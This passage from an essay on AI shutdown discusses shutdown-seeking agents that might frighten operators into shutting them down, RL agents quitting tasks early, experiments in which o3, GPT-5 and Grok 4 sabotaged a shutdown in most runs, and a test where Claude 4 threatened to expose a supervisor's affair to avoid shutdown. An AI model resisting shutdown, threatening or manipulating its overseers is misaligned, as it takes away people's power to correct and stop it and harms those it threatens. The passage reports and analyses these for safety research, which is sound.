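To get any work from such a system, designers would have to make shutdown depend on finishing a task. The main difficulty with this, which Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that the agent might manipulate people into shutting it down sooner. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 point, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the honest task takes 200 steps. Shutdown after finishing the task is then worth about 0.13 at the start. If the agent could frighten its operators into shutting it down after 10 steps, shutdown would be worth about 0.90. Without discounting, the agent would gain nothing from being shut down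 sooner, but it would still do better by making threats if they were more likely to succeed than the task.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem. At a minimum, operators would need to ensure that bad behaviour never leads to shutdown more quickly or reliably than good work. This is awkward because shutting down a badly behaved system is normally the safe response. The agent might also create other systems to help it get shut down, and those systems might not have the goal of shutting themselves down.

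The Crafter agent and the robot of Yang and colleagues both learned to quit before they had mastered their tasks, which suggests another difficulty. A shutdown-seeking agent would need a reward that makes shutdown attractive, but not too early. Its training would also probably consist of many episodes, each followed by a reset, so it might learn to seek the end of a task or a restart rather than the permanent shutdown its designers intended.

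### No drive does not mean no avoidance

The cases of self-termination show that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically give agents an overriding drive to survive, but they don't show that agents rarely avoid shutdown or that such avoidance is harmless. When continuing an episode earns more reward than ending it, an agent with no survival drive behaves much like an agent that has one.

Tests of language models show the difference. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) warned thirteen models of a shutdown partway through a series of maths problems, as in the shutdown test described earlier. Three of the most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else,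 Grok 4 still avoided it in 2% of runs.

In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped avoiding shutdown altogether when given clearer instructions on how to comply. They also stopped when told they were being shut down so that someone could wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A survival drive should have given them a reason to resist in that case. Their original task of finishing the problems better explains why they had avoided shutdown, since nobody had at first told them that shutdown mattered more.

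Three models avoided shutdown in about nine out of ten runs under the original instructions, but the evidence that a survival drive was behind this is weak. Thorstad notes that the experiment involved no significant harm and that most of the thirteen models resisted much less. The experiment therefore can't show that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe.

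An agent without a survival drive is not limited in what it might do to stay on. Thorstad also describes a test in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Such a threat would harm a real supervisor equally whether the model made it to survive or to protect an assigned goal. The motive would matter to engineers trying to prevent the threat. If the model is protecting a goal, changing the goal or making clear that shutdown takes priority may be enough, but a survival drive would persist after such a change.
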